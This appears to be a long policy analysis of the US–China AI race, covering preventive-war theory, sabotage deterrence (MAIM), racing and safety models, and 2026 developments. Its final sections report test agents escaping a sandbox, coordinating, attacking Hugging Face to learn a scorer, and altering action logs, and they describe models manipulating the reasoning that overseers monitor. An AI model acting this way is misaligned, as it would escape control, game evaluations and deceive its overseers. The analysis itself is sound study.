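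More recent figures point to a wider gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. A recent change in the index's methods had set Chinese models back slightly. The same article suggested that the gap could reach nine months as Chinese companies lost access to rented chips and to the answers of American models. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had reportedly delayed releases because it was short of chips.

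America's advantage in chips is much larger than its advantage in models, because each step up in capability needs several times more computing power than the one before. ChinaTalk reports an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months. That is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If that ratio held, the United States would need more than 150 times China's computing power for chips alone to give it a 24-month lead, the top of the range Anthropic hopes for.

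### How China narrows the gap

The Institute for Progress thinks distillation closes about half of the 13-month gap, leaving 6.5 months, which is close to the gap observers measure. But it had little evidence beyond a few experiments, such as those DeepSeek ran with its R1 model. ChinaTalk suspects that the benefit of following is larger, because Chinese companies can also buy training data and practice environments at a fraction of the price a few months after American companies have used them. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese laboratories could do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from America. They single out distillation as both important and fixable.

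American companies have started to limit distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and ChinaTalk reports that, according to Anthropic's early evidence, this cuts the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. But a model working as a programmer has to show its code and the actions it takes on the customer's computer, and a Chinese laboratory can test which code works and train on that. In September 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting 151 million exchanges with its models, mostly on software engineering and long tasks. Programming is also the skill that AI research most needs, so the part of the lead that matters most for recursive self-improvement may be the hardest to protect. Even if American companies ended distillation completely, the Institute for Progress figures imply a lead of about 13 months, just inside the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants.

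Spies could do far more damage, because they can take a whole model, including one that its maker has never released. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would withstand the best efforts of the most capable states. In 2025, experts generally placed AI companies at level two or three, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought it very unlikely that quick fixes over a few months would raise them to four or five. AI may since have made defence or theft easier, and it isn't clear which effect is larger. A thief would also need the skill to run and improve the stolen model.

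80,000 Hours notes that most Chinese AI companies also publish the weights of their best models, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and build on them. One company's advance can then become the starting point for the others, and for foreign governments. These models can already do serious damage. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3 read security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Even if the United States led in hacking, many other countries would have capable tools of their own, and could use the same models to find and fix their own weaknesses.

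With a lead of eight months and a speed-up of 1.9 times, the United States would be about 15 months ahead, measured in progress at the old pace, by the time China reached today's American frontier. That might be worth a great deal in software, intelligence and cyberwarfare, but it would not be enough time to design, build and deploy the hardware for a disarming strike. With a speed-up of five times, the lead would be 40 months, and Aschenbrenner's case would look much stronger, provided that no one stole the model, its makers still controlled it, and China had not used the eight months to protect its weapons.

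## Whether a rival would wait to be overtaken

Even on optimistic assumptions, the United States would need months or years to turn better AI into a position from which it could dictate terms. China could use that time to catch up, negotiate or attack. Political scientists have long studied why countries start wars against rivals that are overtaking them. Their theory gives some idea of how large a shift in power China would have to expect, and how little damage from a war, before it would attack.

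### Why a promise may not be enough

War destroys things that both sides want, so governments should nearly always be able to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. If one country has an 80% chance of defeating another, both would gain by dividing whatever they dispute roughly 80 to 20 instead of fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from this argument but concludes that the run-up to superintelligence still carries a significant risk of war.

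The post relies on *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) by James Fearon, who also wrote the chapter in Kreps and colleagues that doubts whether AI could disarm a nuclear power. Fearon thinks bargains sometimes fail because governments have reasons to hide their weaknesses or exaggerate their resolve, and so misjudge each other. But a bargain can also fail when both sides understand each other perfectly, because one side will later be strong enough to break it and can't prove now that it won't. This is called the commitment problem.

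Fearon's main example is 1914. Germany's leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and they could do so without expecting a Russian invasion. A stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans, which might tear apart Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia would have had good reason to promise restraint if that would prevent a war, but nobody would have believed the promise, because a stronger Russia could have pushed harder anyway and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon concludes that a declining country attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. He does not think this fear caused the First World War on its own, only that it made Berlin much more willing to risk war.

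China would face a similar problem during an American sprint. The United States might sincerely promise, as Aschenbrenner proposes, to leave the Chinese government alone. But once it had a decisive advantage, nobody could hold it to that promise, and a later president might decide to break it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war especially plausible when a country cannot credibly commit to not using its AI to dominate others.

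Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), considers a way to make the promise binding. America could require its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rules. He suspects Washington would not want to restrict itself so tightly. Beijing would also need a way to verify that the AI had these rules.

### When attacking pays

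Fearon turned the argument into a small model. A rising country and a declining one dispute a prize worth 1 each year. Every year the rising country makes a demand, and the declining country either accepts or goes to war. War brings the declining country a one-time loss of c, and the winner takes the whole prize from then on. The rising country would win a war in the first year with probability p₁ and a war in any later year with probability p₂.

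Both countries care somewhat less about the future than the present, and δ is the weight they give next year relative to this year. If δ is 0.9, next year's prize is worth 0.9 today and the following year's is worth 0.81. The prizes from this year onward, continuing forever, add up to 1/(1 − δ), which is 10.

If the declining country attacks now, it can expect its chance of winning multiplied by the value of the whole prize, minus the cost of war:

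(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c

If it waits, the rising country will use its new strength to demand as much as it can without provoking a war. That comes to a share of p₂ + c(1 − δ) every year. The most the rising country can offer in return for peace is the whole of this year's prize, so waiting is worth at most:

1 + δ(1 − p₂ − c(1 − δ))/(1 − δ)

Attacking pays when war now is worth more than waiting, which simplifies to Fearon's condition:

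δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose the two countries are evenly matched today, so p₁ is 0.5, and a war would cost 2, or a fifth of the whole prize. With δ at 0.9, the declining country should attack if the rising country's later chance of winning exceeds about 58%, which is only eight percentage points above its chance today. If the later chance were 70%, war now would be worth 3 to the declining country and waiting would be worth at most 1.9.

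The formula holds only while the rising country demands less than the whole prize. Once its later demand reaches 100%, the declining country can expect nothing after this year, so waiting is worth at most 1. War now is worth 5 − c, where c is the loss from fighting. If c is 4 or more, the declining country never gains by attacking, even if the rising country is certain to become unbeatable.

The table shows how the result changes with the balance of power today, keeping δ at 0.9.

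| Rising country's chance of winning now | Attack pays if its later chance exceeds (when war costs 1) | Attack never pays if war costs at least |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 6 |
| 50% | 57% | 4 |
| 70% | 79% | 2 |
| 90% | never | 0 |

A declining country has the most to gain from attacking while it is still strong. If America already had a 90% chance of winning a war, China would gain little by starting one. The danger of an attack is therefore greatest early in a sprint, before the lead has produced much military power. The top row describes a strong country about to be overtaken by a weaker one, which is how Washington might see its position if China began to pull ahead in AI.

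The speed of the shift matters too. Suppose the rising country's chance of winning climbs from 50% to 100% in ten yearly steps of five points instead of one jump. Fearon's condition then fails at every step, even if war costs nothing, so the two countries can always find a peaceful bargain. But the rising country has to make concessions early. If war costs 2, it must give its rival three-quarters of the first year's prize, although the two are evenly matched, to make up for what the rival will lose later. People who want to build first propose making the generous offer only after victory.

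### How nuclear weapons change the calculation

Aschenbrenner's plan is meant to give America the largest shift in power the model allows, a 100% chance of winning a later war. China also knows that a war with America could turn nuclear, which would do enormous harm. If we set that harm at 40, four times the value of everything in dispute, no shift in power could make the war worth starting.

A rival would be more likely to try a limited attack. Katzke and Futerman warn that it might strike data centres or chip factories, hoping to contain the war that followed. Its main risk would then be escalation. If a limited attack could settle the contest as thoroughly as a war, and nuclear war counted as a loss of 40, an evenly matched rival facing total defeat would gain by attacking as long as the chance of nuclear war was below 10%.

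An attack that only delayed the leader would be worth much less. Suppose the two countries share the prize equally while the balance of power lasts. One more year of balance is then worth 0.45 to the declining country, and the attack is worthwhile only if the chance of nuclear war is about 1% or less. Nobody can put a real number on the harm from nuclear war, so these figures show only how much the value of an attack depends on whether sabotage would stop a sprint or just slow it.

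The model also assumes that the loser gets nothing, but Chinese leaders might consider the end of Communist Party rule far worse. If they counted it as a further loss of 10, whether it came through war or through being overtaken, they would accept a war costing up to 8 instead of 4. This is a strong reason for a leading country to avoid talk of changing its rivals' governments. Katzke and Futerman cite Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" as an example of what would alarm Beijing and Moscow.

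Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a country might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

### Deterring a sprint by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope this temptation to attack can create stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was head of the AI company Scale AI when they wrote it. They expect great powers to sabotage any rival that seems about to reach superintelligence alone. They argue that if every government expects sabotage, none will think a sprint worth starting. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear war.

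The sabotage would escalate in stages, from covert interference through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, giving the target several chances to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that current conditions make the threat credible. The largest data centres are hard to hide underground, most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful country could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. Companies could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would slow their research.

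Under nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts before its rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison leaves out that Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, while China and the United States both have them.

Supporters of MAIM expect sabotage, and they also advise governments to discuss which projects would provoke it, let each other inspect AI facilities, and avoid fortifying data centres in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a stopgap for some years, until countries can build something more reliable. They expect the threat of sabotage to encourage inspections, since governments will not accept intrusive checks without a strong reason.

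In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed an international agreement to halt frontier AI development, which its members would enforce by air strikes on data centres if necessary. Under his proposal, countries would agree on the rules before anyone enforced them, while under MAIM they could threaten each other without an agreement.

### Whether the threat would work

A threat needs a clear trigger. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney point out that everyone can recognise a nuclear launch, while AI improves gradually, so a country could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks suggests drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human help. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI,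 objects that this is about the latest point at which a rival could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the process would take months or years under most projections, and that vague limits can still deter. Nobody has stated exactly how bad a cyberattack on America's power grid would have to be to bring a military response, yet no rival has taken the grid down.

Events since then support part of each argument. AI has roughly doubled the speed of research at Anthropic while people still choose the problems, so the change is slow enough for a rival to notice. But there has been no single day when anyone could say the company had crossed a line.

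Foreign governments would also have to see the change. Abecassis thinks the proposal is circular here because MAIM's supporters want countries to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections a country may not know when to carry out the threat. He would instead set the limits on things that are easier to watch, such as chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that inspections could support earlier limits, but they also want to keep the limit on automated research.

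Sabotage might also fail to stop a determined country. In the war games Abecassis has seen, which he concedes were few, America and China routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both continued at a slower pace. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If that is right, a rival can delay the other country's project but not make itself safe, and delay is much less valuable, as the example above suggests. Abecassis expects a country in that position to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would make escalation more likely.

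A country might not dare to attack. In 2018 the United States announced that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think that Chinese leaders could prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and that America might mistake a sincere threat for a bluff. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on gradual escalation to solve these problems. Early, limited sabotage would show that the threat was serious and give both governments time to negotiate before anyone fired a missile. But the sabotage would also give the target a reason to retaliate early.

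Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a country whose rival threatens to attack its AI programme might as well keep going and hope the attack fails, since it would also lose the programme by giving in. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could still push a country towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection instead of research. This is a reasonable argument that the threat would slow a race, but in making it they give up much of the claim that the threat would prevent one.

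Rehman and colleagues also fear that bad intelligence about a rival's progress could trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but blame the race, since governments would spy on each other and consider sabotage whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. That reply is convincing, and it makes the case for building first look worse. The critics have good reason to doubt that the threat of sabotage would keep a stable peace, but a rival that fails to deter a sprint may still try to stop it.

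Eight months after writing his article with Wildeford, Delaney estimated a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that America would then back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance of the outcome MAIM's supporters expect. The same figures imply a 42% chance of a serious Chinese attack, and a 17% chance that China attacks and America refuses to back down. These are one person's guesses, and he treats the three questions as largely independent. Still, a plan with a one-in-six chance of starting a fight between nuclear powers would be very hard to defend.

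### Protecting the lead can provoke an attack

A rival that can keep up has less reason to attack. Delaney thinks China may be confident that it can follow closely behind America, or steal the leading models, so that no decisive gap ever opens. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap.

Locking down the laboratories, as Aschenbrenner wants, or cutting off smuggled chips and distillation, as Anthropic wants, would protect the American lead but also make it harder for China to keep up without using force. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the pressure to use force to be strongest for countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia. Such a country might choose preventive war if it believed it could no longer steal its rivals' best models or disrupt their work.

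Stronger physical defences involve the same conflict. A rival would gain less by attacking data centres that could survive an attack. For this reason, *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making America's AI industry more resilient, along with developing defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. It does not present this as a way to win the race. MAIM's supporters worry that a country fortifying its AI projects will look as if it is preparing to dominate everyone else. Both could be right, depending on the timing. A country that already had strong defences would discourage attack, but one that started building them in the middle of a sprint might give its rival a reason to strike before they were finished.

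### What leaders would have to believe

All these calculations depend on what Chinese leaders expect. If they think of AI as a useful technology that will spread gradually, like electricity, they will see no large shift in power coming and no reason to fight over it. They would consider an attack only if they believed that AI would transform military power, that the change would come too quickly for them to catch up, and that attacking would work.

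RAND's main study of the question is Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Burdette and Demelash ask whether countries might go to war to secure AI's advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to a rival. The leader could therefore also be the attacker, perhaps to stop a close competitor from catching up. The newsletter Import AI summarizes a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, as answering yes, "if people believe in powerful AI".

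Many leaders probably don't yet believe that AI could let a rival overtake them. Rendall and colleagues list several reasons to expect restraint. Nobody has seen a superintelligent system, so officials are likely to dismiss the idea as science fiction. It is also unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI project, and strikes on data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. An American breakthrough could surprise them, and they could realise what it meant only when it was too late to respond.

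This scepticism may be the strongest reason to think a rival would wait, but a sprint tends to undermine that scepticism. Its supporters have to persuade Washington that superintelligence will decide the future of the world, and they make that case in essays Beijing can also read. Delaney expects Chinese awareness to grow greatly as AI's effects become more visible. Rendall and colleagues most fear an attack when one side's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself, which is also when Aschenbrenner expects America to pull ahead.

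Import AI describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. If they explain how powerful AI may become, leaders can prepare for it but may also become more willing to attack. If they say little, they have to hope that the machines will bring stability. Rendall and colleagues stress another drawback of saying little. Officials who think superintelligence is science fiction will not fear a preventive war over it, but they also will not guard against losing control of it.

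Even leaders who take AI seriously could misjudge who is ahead. Governments can count missiles, but AI capability is hard to measure, and a country might not know that an enemy had broken into its networks. Each side could therefore believe it would win a war. Fearon describes a similar mistake before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russia's leaders were almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese had much better intelligence, but could not explain why they might win without giving away their plans. An American government with a powerful secret model would face the same difficulty. Showing Beijing what the model could do might discourage an attack, but it might also help China defend itself or copy the work.

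### Taiwan

Taiwan is the most likely place for an AI race to lead to war. China claims the island, which has chip factories, as its territory. Rendall and colleagues expect such a race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

Fearon's article helps explain why such a place is hard to bargain over. Some territory makes its owner stronger, so giving up even a little can weaken a country in every later negotiation. He gives the example of a few tiny islands that Stalin demanded from Finland in 1939. The Finns refused, partly because they did not trust him to stop there, and the Soviet Union went to war. Powell (2006) shows that disputes of this kind have the same basic cause as preventive wars, which is that one side stands to gain power and cannot credibly promise not to use it.

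Fearon found that war over territory that adds to military power is possible only if even the smallest transfer would sharply change the military balance, because otherwise the two sides could trade it piece by piece. Chip factories fit this condition better than most territory, since a few sites produce most of the best chips and neither government would find it easy to share them. China might not be able to run captured factories without foreign machines and parts, but it could still deprive America of their output.

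Export controls make a blockade more attractive to China, which already has trouble buying the best chips and so would lose less than America if production stopped. A blockade would also spare China from having to attack the American mainland, although it might still lead to war between the two countries. It would not work quickly, because American companies would keep the chips they already had. A sprint of a few months might be over before the shortage mattered, but one that took several years would be much more exposed.

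A war over Taiwan might also remove some of the restraint that protects data centres in the United States. Delaney thinks that Chinese leaders would find it hard to order an attack on American soil in peacetime, but that such an attack would seem much less outlandish once the two countries were fighting.

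## Whether a lead buys time for safety

Even if China neither attacked nor caught up, the United States would still have to make its strongest systems safe before relying on them. Aschenbrenner thinks a country with a comfortable lead could pause near the end of the race to do this. Critics reply that a country gets far ahead by putting speed before caution and has to keep doing so to stay ahead, so it would have no spare time to pause.

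### What the extra time is for

Extra time is useful only if researchers know what to do with it. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models could barely act on their own or deceive people. Working on those dangers then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI to do what its makers intend) could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

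Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how this reasoning can support racing. If safety researchers learn most from the strongest models, and can also use them for that research, then slowing down early would slow safety research too. On this view, a leader should hurry until it is close to building powerful AI, then pause. They reject racing and expect it to make safety research less effective, but the argument gives a reason to think a late pause might be worth more than an early one. A late pause would also leave the leader doing its most important safety work on the most dangerous systems anyone had built, while its rival caught up.

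### A model of teams that can cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of the problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random skill level, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, wins.

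The winner's safety level is its chance of building an AI that works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.6 has a 40% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind which team succeeds if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

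Suppose two teams have skills of 0.7 and 0.4, can see each other's skill, and have an enmity of 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score (skill minus safety) is 0.1. To beat that, the other team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, so winning would be worth a little less than 0.3 to it. Losing is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, because the leader has a 0.6 chance of succeeding and the other team values that success half as much as its own. The other team therefore has no reason to cut safety to win.

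If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, its score would fall to 0, and the other team could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning that way would give the other team a payoff of nearly 0.4, more than the 0.35 it would get by losing. To avoid this, the leader stays at 0.6 and accepts a 40% chance of disaster.

The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.6. If the lead were 0.6 instead, the leader could be completely safe, which is Aschenbrenner's point. But if the lead were still 0.3 and enmity were 1, the chance of disaster would be 70%.

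A sprint is likely to change both the lead and the enmity. If it raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. In this model, a sprint makes the winner safer only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than the enmity does. Talk of ending a rival's system of government raises enmity, so it reduces safety as well as risking war.

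The table shows the chance of disaster averaged over all possible team skill levels. In the first three rows, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as the largest possible skill advantage. In the last row, skill can vary twice as much, so dropping precautions matters less.

| Situation | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
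| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, skill matters twice as much | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win. A team suffers from its own recklessness only if it wins, so a team with a one-in-five chance of winning has less to lose by skimping on safety than a team with a one-in-two chance.

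Knowing how skilled the teams are can also raise the danger. Armstrong and colleagues find that the danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, because every team then behaves as if it were average. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut corners on safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind must cut corners too. But with enmity at 0.5, it is safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own. If teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can even lower the risk, because the winner will probably be strong enough not to need to cut corners.

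### How later models change the result

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to the others. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms keep choosing how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the risk is low, the firms race forever, but a high enough risk prevents this. Here, hiding progress makes things worse, because firms that conceal their strongest models until release find it harder to sustain a slower pace. The two results are compatible, since seeing a rival's progress can frighten a team that decides only once but reassure a firm that would slow down if it knew its rival was slowing too. American companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them, so the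 newer result matters a good deal.

*Racing to the Precipice* uses a single number, enmity, to represent how bad losing is compared with disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) measures the harm of disaster separately, and that harm can be far greater than the benefit of winning. In its model, two countries choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts. If the countries are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe, both race. If one is well ahead, it may pause because it can probably win anyway, while the other keeps racing because it has a small chance of overtaking.

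A simple example shows why the size of the lead matters. Suppose racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as a safe victory is good. A country that raced and won would expect 0.85 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.65, so if its rival had stopped, it would do better to stop as well. But if the rival was certain to race and win, stopping would leave the same 15% risk and bring no victory, for an expected value of −1.5, so racing would be less bad. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the general argument that a danger both sides face whatever they do doesn't affect their choice, so they race however large it is.

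The leader escapes this trap if it is far enough ahead to win while being careful, because its own caution then lowers the risk. That is the best theoretical case for a lead. But the country behind may become more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this effect, and a rival that takes more risks and then catches up would cancel the benefit of the leader's caution. The leader also has to know what its rival is doing. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk would stop if their rivals stopped, but when they cannot watch each other properly, each waits for the other to give up first.

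### How much safety a few months could buy

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers the final stretch of AI development, from when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months, about 15 for the first half of the progress and three for the second. Gan places three-quarters of the danger in those last three months.

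He assumes that the chance of catastrophe at full speed is between 25% and 75%. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also sets his model so that a 12-month pause cuts the 75% to about 40%, because safety researchers keep learning while capability stands still. On these assumptions, a seven-month pause, about the usual estimate of the American lead, would leave the risk above 50%.

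A pause would be more useful if stronger models made safety research more productive. Gan assumes that a month of safety work teaches researchers the same amount at every stage. Amodei disputes this with his comparison to bacteria. If he is right, a few months of safety work at the end could achieve far more than the same months at the start.

The gains also depend on who slows down. In Gan's model, three competing laboratories finish in 18 months, while a common rule chosen for their joint benefit would extend that to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. When only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others slow only part of the way. A country whose companies are racing each other can't use its lead for safety unless its government requires all of them to slow down, because the first company to pause alone would lose its place to the next.

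### Tegmark's argument that nobody would win

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who also works on AI safety, criticized the entente strategy in October 2024, soon after Amodei proposed it. In *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024), he argues that a Western sprint would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and that both sides would cut corners to win. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he calls this one a "suicide race" because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so everyone loses if either side finishes.

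He challenges those who disagree to publish a plan for controlling such a system. He would not believe a company that said its plan was secret, because a company that lost the race would still be better off if the winner could control its AI, and so would have every reason to share a plan that worked.

Tegmark wants countries to develop "tool AI", which people can control and which helps them reach specific goals. Each government would adopt national safety standards for its own protection, as governments already do for medicines and aircraft. Governments would not allow an AGI until its developers had shown in numbers that it was safe, much as the makers of jet engines must show a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. Tool AI is controllable by definition, but regulators would still have to determine which systems qualify, and a controllable system might help someone build an uncontrollable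 one.

Supporters of the entente can accept that losing control of AI would be a catastrophe. Their best answer is that the race has no winner only if someone builds the most powerful AI before learning how to control it. A leader could stop just short of that point and use its strongest models to solve the problem of control, whereas holding back from the start might let a less careful rival get there first. Even someone who fears a lasting Chinese dictatorship more than an AI disaster needs this answer, because a Chinese government that lost control of its AI couldn't maintain a dictatorship.

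Whether a lead buys time for safety depends on whether researchers could solve the problem within the lead and whether the leader would then stop. Tegmark doubts both. There is now some evidence on each.

### What happened in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and attacked part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

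METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. It had mistakenly given many of them impossible tasks, and some looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly in the hope of learning how the automated scorer worked.

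The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of those active on the message board during the attack joined in anyway, because they were generally willing to help the others. Some ran experiments to help the group learn, even though doing so would probably ruin their own scores. Many also wanted to alter the records of their own actions to fool the scorer, and the investigators found small alterations in about 7% of the records they examined.

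Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident, which happened in a test with weakened safeguards and impossible tasks, not in normal use. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Amodei, writing in September, thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, that could happen in about the time China would need to catch up, and a leader would have to start using its lead for safety work almost at once.

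OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that month in *An Alien Mind* that he believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. This supports Tegmark's view that control lags behind capability. But Pachocki also observes that researchers' progress on alignment has mostly come together with progress in AI itself, and he considers OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both points fit the entente's answer better than Tegmark's.

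### Whether the leader would know when to stop

A leader that plans to pause shortly before building powerful AI needs a reliable sign that it is close. One of the best current signs is the written reasoning that models produce before they act, called the chain of thought. OpenAI avoids training its models on whether this reasoning looks good, so that they have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to alter the records of their actions but made little effort to disguise their reasoning, and investigators could read their motives in it.

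Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which the company does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing it down. He expects confidence in monitoring to limit progress more and more. A leader close to building powerful AI would therefore need warning signs more than it does today, but the ones it had would be weaker.

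Tests before release can miss problems too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks produced failures that existing tests had not caught. The company paused access, then restored some of it after adding new tests and monitoring. A careful developer should react this way, but OpenAI learned of the failures by using the model. With a system powerful enough to give its owner a decisive advantage, finding failures during use could be too late. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) calls the July attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

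On Gan's timetable, a leader that waited for danger to become obvious might not notice it until the last three months, when capability was advancing fastest. Stopping earlier would be safer, but it would mean giving up ground to a rival over a danger that officials could not yet see.

### Whether anyone would let it stop

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of the company's latest models. OpenAI had also put its largest planned training run on hold until smaller runs gave more evidence of alignment. Its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which models could use tools. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the runs it monitors, so caution takes computing power as well as time.

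This is evidence that a leading developer will slow down after a serious failure, although a two-week pause uses up very little of a seven-month lead. Pachocki's essay also shows the pressure against slowing down. He doesn't think greatly speeding up AI research is the right collective choice for the research community, yet OpenAI directs its work towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier.

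A government racing to build powerful AI would feel the same pressure, and would already have told the public why it could not stop. If the reason was that China must not catch up, it would still apply near the finish, when each month of pause would let China get closer. Officials would also have a reasonable argument for building one more model first. Pachocki considers the need for defences against other people's AI the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly, though he warns against using it as an excuse for recklessness. Because nobody in Washington seems to know how large a lead is enough, officials would also have no clear point at which to slow down and use the lead for safety.

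The US government has become more interested in AI safety but no more willing to slow down. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements in May for the government to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, a sharp change for an administration that had wanted to beat China without guardrails. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so each company still has as much to gain from going faster.

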